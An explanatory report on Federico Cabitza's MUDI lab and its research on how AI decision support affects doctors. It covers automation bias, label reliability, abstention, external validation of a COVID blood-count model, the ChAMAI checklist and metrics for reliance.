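# Federico Cabitza's MUDI lab at Milano-Bicocca and its research on AI-supported decisions

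## Who belongs to the MUDI lab, and who works with it?

The MUDI lab (Modeling Uncertainty, Decisions and Interaction) is a computer science research group at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Federico Cabitza, an associate professor of computer science, heads the group. It studies how advice from artificial intelligence (AI) affects the judgement of doctors and sometimes other professionals. The group does much of its work with Galeazzi-Sant'Ambrogio, a research hospital in Milan.

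One example illustrates the problem that connects the group's work. A radiologist looks at an X-ray of a spine and correctly concludes that nothing is broken. A computer program then marks a fracture that is not there, and the radiologist changes the diagnosis. Such a program is a decision support system, software that gives advice on a case but leaves the decision to a person. Following its wrong advice is called automation bias, which the group measures in cases where the person was right beforehand. A radiologist who relies on the program for years may also lose the ability to read X-rays alone. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. To tell that the program was wrong, somebody also has to know that the spine was intact. Researchers call this the ground truth, the labels they take as correct when they train or test a model. In medicine, it is often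 just the judgement of several experts.

An accuracy score for the program alone would count one mistake here, but it would not show that the doctor had abandoned a correct answer.

### The 2017 viewpoint

Cabitza and two physicians from Florence, Rasoini and Gensini, set out this worry early, in *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (2017), a short opinion piece in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. They observed that hardly anyone had compared care with and without such systems, least of all for effects on patients' health. They also cited two experiments on how computer advice affects the people who read it. In one, 50 people read mammograms, and sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) fell by 14% among the more discriminating readers on difficult images that software had marked. In the other, 30 residents in internal medicine read electrocardiograms,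 and their accuracy dropped from 57% to 48% when the tracings carried wrong computer diagnoses.

Both figures are for people working with the aid switched on. They are evidence of over-reliance, and only indirectly of deskilling, which takes time and would appear once the aid was removed.

In another example from the viewpoint, a model trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients rated those who also had asthma as less likely to die. In the records, 5.4% of the patients with asthma died, compared with 11.3% of those without it. But the hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the model had no information about this practice. A doctor who trusted its output might have sent home the patients who most needed to be admitted. The researchers could trace the error because one of their models, unlike the others, had rules they could read.

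Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini also pointed out that doctors often disagree about what a scan or sign shows, partly because the scan or sign is itself ambiguous, and that a model trained on the doctors' labels inherits this ambiguity. They concluded that regulators should ask for proof of clinically important improvements over usual care, not just performance metrics.

The piece drew replies within months. McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017), in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?*, accepted the concerns but thought they applied to many analytical methods and had more to do with poor study design than with machine learning. In the mammogram study, they noted, the loss occurred among 6 of the 50 readers, while the other 44 improved on the easier cancers. In the electrocardiogram study, overall accuracy rose with computer support. The correction is fair and considerably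 weakens the mammogram example, but it does not explain away the drop among residents who saw wrong advice, since a system can help on average and still lead people into error on the cases it gets wrong. Licitra, Trama and Hosni (2017), in their JAMA letter *Benefits and Risks of Machine Learning Decision Support System*, proposed treating the unintended consequences as opportunities to improve the methods.

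### The members and their two traditions

Cabitza has led the lab since December 2019, according to the *Curriculum Vitae of Federico Cabitza* from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research foundation in Trento. In 2025 the lab had eleven members, three of them tenured academics. The professors on MUDI Lab's *Team* page are Cabitza, Davide Ciucci and Italo Zoppis. The lab calls itself a "research lab" and a "group", not a "school".

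Two rather different traditions meet there. Cabitza comes from the study of cooperative work, which looks at how people coordinate through shared documents and software. His 2007 doctoral thesis dealt with electronic patient records and coordination in hospitals, according to MUDI Lab's *Bio*. From 2008 to 2011 he also worked part-time as an analyst on hospital software, including a system for prescribing drugs and managing chemotherapy. Someone with that training tends to look at how the ward works as well as at the program, and in the asthma example, what happened on the ward explains the data.

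The other tradition is mathematical. MUDI Lab's *Research* page lists rough sets and three-way decision among its subjects. Ciucci and Andrea Campagner, the lab's most prolific former doctoral student, specialize in both. A rough set describes a category when the available data can't determine exactly what belongs to it. Suppose a hospital groups patients with identical records and wants to identify those who have a disease. The lower approximation of the set of ill patients contains every patient whose entire group has the disease. The upper approximation contains every patient whose group includes at least one person with the disease. The boundary contains patients whose groups include people with and without it. A three-way decision rule classifies patients in the lower approximation as ill and those outside the upper approximation as not ill, and abstains on the boundary.

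It may be more honest for a decision support system to abstain. The same mathematics also suits ground truth on which experts disagree, the problem raised in the 2017 viewpoint. Campagner's *Curriculum Vitae* shows that Ciucci and Cabitza both co-wrote his 2024 review of three-way decision in machine learning, a sign of how far the two lines of research have merged. Campagner's thesis, on learning from imprecise data and drawing cautious conclusions from it, won the European Association on Artificial Intelligence's dissertation award for 2023.

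Campagner belongs to a line of doctoral students whom Cabitza supervised or co-supervised. Their money has come from quite varied places.

| Doctoral researcher | Years | Source of funds | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Campagner | 2018–2023 | Link Up, a consultancy for hospitals, then the ministry | Learning from imprecise data; metrics for AI-supported decisions |
| Lorenzo Famiglini | 2021–2024 | Ministry | Calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right; tests of explanations |
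| Chiara Natali | 2022–2026 | No scholarship | Frictional AI, meaning decision support that slows the user down on purpose; deskilling |
| Caterina Fregosi | 2023–2026 | InXAID, a national project under Cabitza | How an AI's stated confidence affects reliance on it |
| Alessia Papale | 2024–2027 | FAIR, a national AI programme | A doctorate within the programme's strand on adaptive AI |
| Gloria Lopiano | 2024–2027 | Fastweb, a telecommunications company | Short, readable decision trees for newborn screening |

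Luca Marconi, a postdoctoral researcher, studies the quality of interaction with conversational agents.

Several of these people have since changed posts, and the team page is out of date. Campagner has been a tenure-track assistant professor in the same department since 1 November 2025 and remains in the lab. Natali finished her doctorate in early 2026. According to her VU Amsterdam profile, she now works there and at Utrecht on a three-year postdoctoral project about what makes a system count as "hybrid intelligence", a term for people and AI working as a combined unit.

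Cabitza took over FBK's Center for Digital Health and Wellbeing in Trento on 1 February 2026, and FBK's *Federico Cabitza* page still lists him as head of the Milan lab. In an interview for FBK Magazine's *AI becoming "normal"* (2026), he said he wanted to make external validation (testing a model on data from places or times not used to build it) a precondition for the centre's projects. He also named appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as a key objective for designers.

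### The Galeazzi hospital

Galeazzi is an IRCCS (*Istituto di Ricovero e Cura a Carattere Scientifico*), a hospital that the Italian state recognises for combining patient care with research. The health ministry grants the title to very few institutes, according to the Santa Lucia Foundation's *IRCCS* page. The criteria in the Camera dei deputati's *Requisiti per l'istituzione degli IRCCS e la loro classificazione* (2025) include health accreditation, efficient organisation and the quality of buildings and equipment. Private institutions can qualify. Galeazzi, which belongs to the private San Donato group, received the title in 2006, according to Assolombarda's *Istituto Ortopedico Galeazzi*.

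The hospital's name changed during the collaboration, which can confuse readers of the group's papers. Until 2022 it was the Istituto Ortopedico Galeazzi, which is how the 2017 viewpoint lists Cabitza's affiliation. In August 2022 it moved to the former Expo site on the edge of Milan and joined with the Istituto Clinico Sant'Ambrogio, a centre for heart disease. Arini (2022), in *Aperto a Rho-Mind il pronto soccorso del nuovo ospedale Galeazzi*, reported the opening of the new emergency department on 22 August. Orthopaedics remains the hospital's main strength. According to GSD International's *Ospedale Galeazzi* page, the old institute performed 75% of all orthopaedic revision operations (those that redo an earlier one) in Italy.

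Cabitza has worked with the hospital's scientific direction, under Giuseppe Banfi, since 2015. He has been formally affiliated with it since 2017 and has co-directed the hospital's Medical Artificial Intelligence Laboratory since 2022. Campagner took up a research post there in November 2022 and has led projects on clinical decision support funded by the Ministry of Health.

A computer science department has no patients, so the hospital supplies clinicians who take part in experiments, X-rays and other images for them to read, and registries that follow people after surgery. The spine surgeon Pedro Berjano heads one such registry, which combines clinical data and images with patient-reported outcomes, usually patients' answers to questionnaires about pain and daily function. In 2019, Cabitza, Banfi and a colleague examined whether the answers in an electronic registry were valid. Later, Campagner,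 Banfi and others used such answers to build a model to serve as a second opinion on which hip and knee patients suit a fast-track pathway. Some patients never return the questionnaire, and a joint study in 2025 tried to predict who would respond.

Some of the shared work has little to do with human reliance on AI. Campagner and the Galeazzi researcher Matteo Briguglio have studied nutrition in orthopaedic surgery, including in a retrospective study of 2,258 adults who had elective spine operations. They also gave a joint talk on the subject, listed in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *Programma Workshop MDW2025* (2025). At other hospitals, the group has worked with Anna Carobene of San Raffaele on models that analyse blood tests, and with Cristina Cereda of the Buzzi children's hospital on newborn screening.

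### Joint work with other groups

The lab's closest academic partner is the University of Pavia. Cabitza and Silvana Quaglini, who works on biomedical informatics at Pavia, run a 30-month national project called InXAID (Interaction with eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in medical decision making). Explainable AI means methods that show users why a model gave its output. The project costs €271,163, of which €191,595 is public funding, and pays for Fregosi's doctorate and a research post in Milan.

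The project has helped to shape doctoral work in Pavia. Laura Bergomi's *Fostering Human-AI interaction*, a proposal from 2024, uses the Milan group's idea of a collaboration protocol, a set of rules for when, in what order and in what form a person and an AI contribute to a decision. Bergomi planned to compare doctors who judge first with doctors who see the AI's advice from the start, and to extend the approach to patients. Her first test bed was ALFABETO, a system that helps clinicians decide whether to admit people with COVID-19 to hospital. Clinicians saw predictions from an interpretable model and from a black-box model with two kinds of explanation. Another Pavia thesis, by Orlowska, has a section on InXAID. This work grew inside a project that Cabitza leads, so it counts as collaboration and doesn't show that outsiders have adopted the protocols.

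Other ties depend on individuals. Carlo Reverberi, a psychologist at Milano-Bicocca, co-wrote the group's 2023 paper on measuring how far an AI dominates a decision. Campagner spent three months of 2021 in Compiègne with Thierry Denoeux, working on representations of uncertainty, and three months of 2022 at the Fraunhofer AICOS centre in Lisbon under Hugo Gamboa. The Lisbon visit led to a series of joint papers, several of them on electrocardiograms, that combine the mathematics of uncertainty with the experiments on doctors. According to his CV, Cabitza has a more recent but substantial relationship with Andreas Holzinger's Human-Centered AI Lab in Graz. Natali held a Swiss government fellowship at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano.

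The idea of friction has spread mainly through Natali. She presented it in *Frictional AI* (Natali, 2024) at the doctoral colloquium of the European conference on computer-supported cooperative work, Cabitza's old field, and went on to organise international workshops. *Better AI with Designed Friction* (2025), a four-page contribution to the Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence conference, proposed a research agenda with the stated hope of founding a community. Ilaria Tiddi, who co-edited the conference proceedings, now works with Natali in Amsterdam.

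### Committees, companies and outside readers

Cabitza also took part in the study group on revising Article 78 of the Italian code of medical ethics, which covers information technology in clinical practice. From 2022 to 2024 he was a member of the Italian Electrotechnical Committee's body for medical equipment and software, and since 2024 he has contributed to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards. These roles let him present the lab's ideas, but they are not evidence that any clause came from the lab. He became an associate editor of the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2020 and is now on its senior advisory board. The journal published the lab's checklist for medical AI studies in 2021, so publication there is weaker evidence of outside approval than later use by people unconnected to the lab would be.

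Cabitza is a partner in RedOpen, a university spin-off with about four employees that assesses the effects of digital systems, particularly AI, on data protection and fundamental rights. Natali's personal page, *Chiara Natali*, mentions an internship there in 2022. Cabitza's University of Milano-Bicocca profile, *Cabitza Federico Antonio Niccolo' Amedeo*, also lists consultancy for Deloitte Italia and for Siemens Healthineers Italia, which sells medical technology. RedOpen stands to gain if buyers and regulators come to believe that AI needs careful assessment, as the lab argues in its research. These commercial interests are a reason to want replications by people without a stake, though they don't make the experiments wrong.

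Outsiders could attempt them without the lab's permission, because the group publishes its metrics as open code and through a free online tool, the Metimeter. Clear cases of use by people who share no authors with the lab are harder to find than citations. The nearest Italian example is *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (2025), by Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues from Pisa and Palermo. They asked ten dental specialists to diagnose photographs of mouth lesions, and made them commit to a first diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. This looks like one of the lab's protocols, but Turchi and colleagues credit the design to cognitive forcing functions, interface devices that make people stop and think, which have their own literature.

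They do draw on Cabitza's argument, from a paper he wrote with Jean-David Zeitoun, that validation in medicine must go beyond statistical accuracy. Their own results gave them reason to agree. They had designed an interface that revealed information step by step to curb over-reliance, but the average weight participants gave to the AI's advice rose from 0.10 to 0.14 when they used it. With ten participants, that increase may well be noise. The interviews were more informative. One senior clinician objected that in practice nobody diagnoses from a picture alone, without asking whether the patient smokes or wears braces.

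## How does the group decide whether a medical model can be trusted?

A model's accuracy is the share of test cases in which its answer matches the label. High accuracy is a reason to trust the model in a hospital only if the labels are right, the model's stated probabilities separate clear cases from doubtful ones, and the hospital's patients resemble the test patients. In a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* ("ML" is machine learning), Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argued that developers seldom make sure that any of these conditions holds. They also complained that researchers report accuracy to two or three decimal places with no margin of error, and treat it as permanent although patients, laboratory equipment and diagnostic criteria all change. The "almost all" in the title is a judgement, not a count. The editorial cites many outside researchers,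 but the group had also examined several of these points in its own studies.

### Labels that may be wrong

Suppose three radiologists read an X-ray independently, each is right 85% of the time, and the majority answer becomes the label. All three are right in 0.85³ = 61.4% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 32.5%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time, so about 6% of the labels treated as the truth are wrong.

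On a yes-or-no question, a model that matches 96% of these labels could have a real accuracy anywhere from 90% to 98%, depending on whether it disagrees with the labels where they are right or where they are wrong. If its disagreements are unrelated to the radiologists' errors, its real accuracy is about 90.5%.

Even the 94% is optimistic, because radiologists tend to misread the same difficult images. If all three are wrong on the same 15% of cases, their majority vote is no more accurate than one radiologist alone.

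In *The elephant in the machine*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2020) had 13 expert radiologists read the same 417 knee scans from MRNet, a public collection from Stanford. Each radiologist said whether the cruciate ligament or the meniscus was torn and how confident they were. On average, their answers matched Stanford's own labels 81% of the time. Any two radiologists gave the same answer in about 82% of cases, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Two standard measures that correct for chance both came to 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

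The group's own metric combines raters' agreement with their confidence and competence. Say two radiologists agree that a ligament is torn, one with 90% confidence and the other with 80%. The chance that neither was guessing is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If each is right 85% of the time, an answer they share is right about 97% of the time, so the pair contributes 0.72 × 0.97 = 0.70. A pair that disagrees contributes zero, and the metric is the average over all pairs and cases. For the knee scans it came to 0.57, lower than the standard measures gave.

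The group estimated that a hospital with radiologists of this quality would need about ten of them per case to get labels that are 95% correct. That figure comes from a cautious inequality. A direct calculation, which assumes that readers make errors independently, gives almost 95% with five. Three readers are too few by either method, and ten is probably a safer guide than five because real readers share errors and the knee labels were less accurate than the theory predicted.

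Voting also discards information. If four of the 13 radiologists see a tear, the label is "no tear", just as if none had. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) propose keeping the disagreement, which they call data perspectivism. They propose it for medicine as well as for more obviously subjective tasks. A developer could, for example, train a model on the proportion 4/13 instead of "no tear".

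Somebody still has to score the model. A developer can compare its output with the spread of radiologists' votes, but a perfect score would then mean only that the model predicts what radiologists say. Four votes out of 13 for a tear do not mean that there is a 31% chance of one, and a surgeon who opens the knee will find either a tear or none. Perspectivism seems most convincing where the category is vague. Where an operation or a post-mortem can settle the matter, its result is a better standard than any way of counting votes, and the 2026 editorial recommends using post-mortem diagnoses where they exist.

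Mistakes in labels can also become entrenched over time, a danger that Natali and Cabitza named "epistemic sclerosis" in 2025. They proposed friction in the labelling process as a remedy. Doctors who work with a model partly echo its advice, so if their diagnoses then serve as labels for the next model, old mistakes could be treated as ground truth.

### When a model should abstain

Some cases stay doubtful however good the labels are, and if a model must always answer, its output doesn't show that doubt. A three-way decision rule lets the model abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, which sends the case to a doctor for a closer look. If the model gives its preferred answer a probability of *p*, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − *p*. Abstaining has a lower penalty when 1 − *p* is more than 0.2, that is, when *p* is below 0.8. A 90% probability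 of fracture therefore produces the answer "fracture", 10% produces "no fracture", and 60% produces an abstention.

The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. If the harm of a missed fracture is set at 1, a false alarm at 0.4 and an abstention at 0.2, the model should answer "fracture" when it estimates the probability of a fracture at above 50%, "no fracture" when it is below 20%, and abstain in between. Someone has to choose these values, which is partly an ethical decision. Cabitza and colleagues make the same point against the AUC (area under the curve), the most common summary of a model's performance. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, and it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no doctor would use.

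The rule also needs good calibration. If a model's confidence is 90% but it is right in only 70% of such cases, each of those answers has an expected loss of 0.3, so the model should have abstained.

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%, even if the model's stated probabilities are unreliable. The developer sets aside 99 cases not used in training and gives each a score that is higher when the model did worse, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, and for each new patient the set includes every answer whose score does not exceed it.

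This works because, when all 100 scores are ranked, the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

If the threshold is 0.7, every answer with a probability of at least 0.3 enters the set. A patient with a 95% probability of fracture gets the single answer "fracture". A patient with a 60% probability gets both "fracture" and "no fracture", which amounts to an abstention.

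The guarantee has limits that matter in medicine. It holds on average, so a hospital could reach 90% overall and do much worse for children, for example. It also ensures only that the label is included, which helps little if the label is wrong. And it no longer holds when new patients differ from the 99.

In *Modeling unknowns*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, Campagner, Biganzoli and colleagues (2025) call on developers to treat uncertainty as an asset instead of a defect to hide. The work in the issue includes RelAI, a system that estimates in real time how reliable an individual prediction is, and benchmarks for spotting patients unlike those in the training data. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) reviewed research on uncertainty together with research on external validation. The two topics are related because estimates of a model's reliability are most likely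 to be wrong in places it has no data from.

### The same model in eight new settings

*The Importance of Being External* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2021) reports the group's most detailed test of this kind. The model diagnosed COVID-19 from routine blood counts, age, sex and whether the patient had suspicious symptoms. Its developers had trained it on 1,736 cases from the first wave at two Milan hospitals, San Raffaele and Galeazzi. The team then ran it on eight other datasets.

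In the table, specificity is the share of uninfected patients the model classified as uninfected. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability and the true outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Similarity is how closely each dataset resembles the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | Similarity |
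|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desio, Italy, spring 2020 | 337 | 91% | 89% | 90% | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Bergamo, Italy, spring 2020 | 249 | 84% | 99% | 93% | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| San Raffaele, Milan, November 2020 | 224 | 85% | 77% | 81% | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Cartagena, Spain | 120 | 60% | 81% | 68% | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Fleury clinics, Brazil | 1,301 | 29% | 95% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
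| Albert Einstein hospital, São Paulo | 2,335 | 31% | 97% | 86% | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Sírio-Libanês hospital, São Paulo | 345 | 37% | 91% | 39% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Addis Ababa, Ethiopia | 400 | 66% | 90% | 79% | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The model did well enough in Bergamo that a developer who tested it only there would have called it a success, but results from Cartagena alone would probably have led them to give up. In Brazil, the model missed about two-thirds of infected patients.

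The accuracy column shows why the group distrusts that measure. At the Albert Einstein hospital, the model was 86% accurate but missed 69% of the infections. Since 84% of the patients there were uninfected, a program that labelled every patient uninfected would have been 84% accurate. At Sírio-Libanês, the model caught slightly more of the infections, but its accuracy was 39% because 334 of the 345 patients had the virus. Its 91% specificity there was calculated from the 11 uninfected patients.

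The team also measured the model's usefulness, using net benefit. Standardised net benefit is the sensitivity minus a penalty for false alarms, and the penalty depends on the probability at which a doctor would act. A perfect test scores 100%. The model scored 79% in Desio and 15% at Albert Einstein. All eight published values fit a threshold of 50%, which Cabitza and colleagues now call arbitrary. A doctor screening for a contagious disease would presumably act on a much lower probability, and the model could score quite differently at that threshold.

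The symptom field was empty for every Brazilian patient, so the model lacked one of its inputs there. That, rather than differences between populations, may explain the Brazilian results. The Ethiopian result is also hard to interpret, because age was missing for all the uninfected patients and only for them.

The group intended its similarity score to warn hospitals of such failures. To compute it, the team swapped each new patient with the nearest training patient and tested whether the swaps disturbed the overall pattern of the training data more than chance would. The team regards a dataset that scores below 0.4 as a demanding test and one that scores above 0.6 as too easy to prove much. Across the eight datasets, similarity correlated strongly with AUC (0.74), but its correlations with net benefit and the Brier score were not statistically significant. The score also gave no warning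 about the Albert Einstein hospital, whose data looked as similar to the training data as the Italian hospitals' data did. Because the score compares whole patterns of inputs, it can't show which input will cause problems for a model.

The model passed the team's own rule, which requires acceptable performance, on each of the three measures, in at least one dataset that is no more than slightly similar to the training data. That seems lenient for a model that missed most infections in three of the eight datasets. Van Calster and co-authors (2023) go further and hold that nobody can ever definitively call a model "externally valid", partly because patient populations vary from place to place. Their objection fits the table well. A hospital in São Paulo needs to know how the model performs there, which a pass on data from elsewhere does not show.

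An outside team has since reached much the same conclusion. In *The external validity of machine learning-based prediction scores from hematological parameters* (2025), Safdari, Keshav and colleagues built new blood-count models in Hyderabad and checked them with the Milan group's method. A model they trained and tested on Brazilian patients had an AUC of 0.86. One trained on San Raffaele patients reached only 0.69 in Brazil and 0.65 in Western Europe. The team recommends training a model on the local population before using it.

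*Sharing reliable information worldwide* (Pennestri, Cabitza and colleagues, 2025) describes two hospitals less than 20 kilometres apart whose data led to significantly different predictions. One was a specialised orthopaedic hospital, where COVID-19 was only a secondary diagnosis.

### The checklist and its users

The group also turned its standards into a checklist that journals could use. In *The need to separate the wheat from the chaff in medical informatics* (2021), Cabitza and Campagner complained that journals were receiving many papers by people who had downloaded a public dataset and mechanically trained a model on it. They proposed 30 questions for authors and reviewers, in six phases from understanding the problem to deployment. The questions cover, for instance, how many people labelled the data, how expert they were and how far they agreed. They also cover whether the paper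 includes a calibration plot, confidence intervals, and a user study to support any claim that doctors can interpret the model.

The current version is called ChAMAI (Checklist for Assessment of Medical AI). In the *ChAMAI checklist*, a reviewer gives up to two points for each of 20 high-priority questions and up to one point for each of the other ten, for a maximum of 50. Calibration is a high-priority question but external validation is not, so a study that skips external validation loses only one point. The group's position has since hardened, and the 2026 editorial calls on leading journals to make external validation a condition of acceptance.

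The checklist is the clearest example of outsiders using the lab's work, mostly to grade the studies in their literature reviews. *AI-Based Noninvasive Blood Glucose Monitoring* reports an average score of 33.5 out of 50. Agreement between its raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.49, lower than the radiologists' agreement on the knee scans, so a difference of a few points between two studies may reflect who scored them. *Assessing the efficacy of machine learning algorithms for syncope classification*, a review of research on fainting, counts a score of at least 70% as high quality.

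Reviewers have also applied the checklist in *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* and in *Predicting adverse drug event using machine learning based on electronic health records*. *External validation of Machine Learning models for COVID-19 detection* also used it, but drew on data from San Raffaele and Galeazzi, so it is weaker evidence of outside interest. The checklist has many alternatives. Zrubka, Kovacs and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2023 and found 24 guidelines and checklists for medical AI, with 704 items in total.

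### The Metimeter

The group's Metimeter tool brings its measures together under six dimensions. Data reliability is how much the people who labelled the data agree beyond chance. Data similarity compares a new dataset with the training data, and robustness is how well the model maintains its performance as the two diverge. Calibration compares the model's stated probabilities with actual outcomes. Utility weighs correct answers against the harm of wrong ones, and human interaction covers what people do with the model's advice.

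## How does the group measure reliance, and does the order of advice matter?

The simplest measure of reliance on an AI is how often people's final answers match its advice, but those matches can include people who would have given the same answer anyway. If a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same answer in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases even if the doctor never sees the advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under what influence* that several widely used measures of reliance have this flaw.

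The group measures the influence of AI advice with a human-first protocol, in which a person commits to a judgement, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. In an AI-first protocol, the person sees the advice from the start, so there is no record of what they thought beforehand. The group also tests the human-first protocol as a way of working.

### The eight reliance patterns

The person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues named all eight. They built on work by another team, Max Schemmer and colleagues, whose two measures use the four combinations in which the person and the AI initially disagree.

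The digits in the table show, in order, whether the first judgement, the advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The counts are invented and represent 200 yes-or-no decisions by doctors at one hospital.

| Pattern | What happens | The group's name | Invented count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Everyone is right throughout | Beneficial reliance | 100 |
| 110 | The doctor drops a right answer that the AI shares | Detrimental under-reliance | 2 |
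| 101 | The doctor resists wrong advice | Beneficial self-reliance | 24 |
| 100 | Wrong advice overturns a right answer | Detrimental over-reliance | 12 |
| 011 | Correct advice fixes a wrong answer | Beneficial over-reliance | 30 |
| 010 | The doctor keeps a wrong answer against correct advice | Detrimental self-reliance | 10 |
| 001 | The doctor drops a wrong answer that the AI shares | Beneficial under-reliance | 2 |
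| 000 | Everyone is wrong throughout | Detrimental reliance | 20 |

Some of the names are awkward. "Beneficial over-reliance" just means that the AI corrected the doctor.

In this hospital, the final decision matches the advice in 162 cases, or 81%. In 120 of those, the doctor had already given the same answer before seeing the advice, so the doctor switched to match it in only 42. Of those changes, 30 corrected a wrong judgement and 12 overturned a right one.

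### From patterns to scores

Automation bias compares the right judgements that wrong advice overturned with those that survived it. If *N* is the number of decisions and n100 is the count for pattern 100, then:

automation bias = [n100 / (N − n100)] × [(N − n101) / n101]

Conservatism bias is keeping a wrong judgement of one's own against correct advice. Its formula has the same form:

conservatism bias = [n010 / (N − n010)] × [(N − n011) / n011]

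Technology impact ignores the patterns and compares the odds of error without and with support. CER is the error rate without the AI and AIER the error rate with it:

technology impact = [CER / (1 − CER)] × [(1 − AIER) / AIER]

The invented doctors were right in 69% of cases before the advice and 78% after it. Technology impact is (0.31/0.69) × (0.78/0.22) = 1.59, and a value above 1 means fewer errors. Automation bias is (12/188) × (176/24) = 0.47, and conservatism bias is (10/190) × (170/30) = 0.30.

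A bias score of 1 means people gave in to the error as often as they avoided it. Campagner and colleagues read scores below or close to 1 as no significant indication of bias. By that standard the hospital shows no significant bias, even though wrong advice overturned 12 of 36 right judgements. Schemmer's measure for the same cases is 24/36, the share of right judgements that people kept, which is easier to interpret.

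Campagner and colleagues prefer their version partly because it uses all *N* decisions, which can narrow the margins of error. This argument is weak, because cases with correct advice contain no information about how people treat wrong advice. The extra cases also shift the score. With the same 12 and 24, automation bias would be 0.25 if there were no other decisions and almost 0.50 if there were thousands. Two hospitals whose doctors handle wrong advice identically could therefore get different scores. The paper also equates an automation bias of 1 with a value of 0 on Schemmer's measure, but the formula gives 0.5.

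Appropriate reliance is harder to count. Patterns 011, 101 and 001 always qualify. When the doctor and the AI agree throughout, the case counts only if the advice raised the doctor's confidence in a right answer or lowered it in a wrong one. This condition is sensible, since the advice may otherwise have had no effect, but it makes the result depend heavily on how doctors rate their own confidence. In the invented hospital, the same 200 decisions give an appropriate reliance of 28% if nobody's confidence changed and 88% if it always moved the right way.

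### Doctors who ignored good advice

Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four human-first experiments with more than 300 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. They now call conservatism bias "self-anchoring bias" and technology impact "AI decision impact".

| Experiment | Participants | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Technology impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 0.02 | 6.94 | 1.06 |
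| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 21 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 0.21 | 1.90 | 1.21 |

Given the group's worries about over-reliance, this is a surprising result. In the MRI and endoscopy experiments, doctors were much more prone to keep their own mistakes than to adopt the AI's. The radiologists gained almost nothing from an AI that was right 80% of the time. (Their automation bias of 0.02 is itself puzzling, since the scores for subgroups in the same experiment run from 0.03 to 0.58.)

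In the ECG experiment, novices who saw advice without an explanation benefited more from the AI than experts did. Their technology impact was 2.07, against 1.13 for experts, and their conservatism bias was 0.51, against 3.80. But their automation bias was also higher, at 0.62 against 0.13.

The radiologists may have been less stubborn than they appeared, for two reasons. First, some of the labels used as ground truth may be wrong. The scans came from the Stanford collection, whose labels the group's own radiologists had matched only 81% of the time. If a label is wrong, a radiologist who sensibly ignores advice that matches it is still counted as showing conservatism bias. Second, people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, so asking for a first judgement could create some of the conservatism that the group then measures. An AI-first protocol can't settle this,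 because it records no first judgement to compare with the final one.

Small samples also make the scores imprecise. For radiologists with low confidence who saw an explanation with the advice, automation bias was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 4.68, so they could fall for wrong advice rarely or most of the time. If nobody in a sample resists wrong advice, n101 is zero and the score is infinite. Adding participants helps only up to a point, because the number of AI errors also matters. In the ECG experiment, the AI was wrong on six tracings, so the score depends partly on how convincing those six errors were.

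### Kasparov's law

The group's earlier work on protocols began with *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2021), a study in which nobody received advice. It drew on former chess champion Garry Kasparov's idea that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat either a strong machine alone or a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

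Twelve radiologists each read 427 knee scans alone. The researchers dropped the most and least accurate, which left ten who were right 80.8% of the time on average. They also trained two models, one 84.5% accurate and the other 81.7%, and simulated eight rules for combining the separate readings. Under one of them, simple majority voting, a radiologist and the weaker model each read the scan, and a second radiologist reads it only if the first two disagree.

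This combination was right 87.7% of the time, significantly more than the stronger model. If *h* is the radiologists' accuracy and *a* is the model's, a majority of three readers with unrelated errors would be right with probability *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*, or 90.6%. Shared mistakes therefore lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Majority voting cleared 91% of the healthy knees, compared with 76% for the stronger model, but it caught only 83% of the injuries, compared with 95%. Another rule, in which a second reader decides whenever the first sees nothing wrong, caught 95% of the injuries, but overall accuracy fell to 81.3%. Which process is better depends on whether missed injuries or false alarms matter more.

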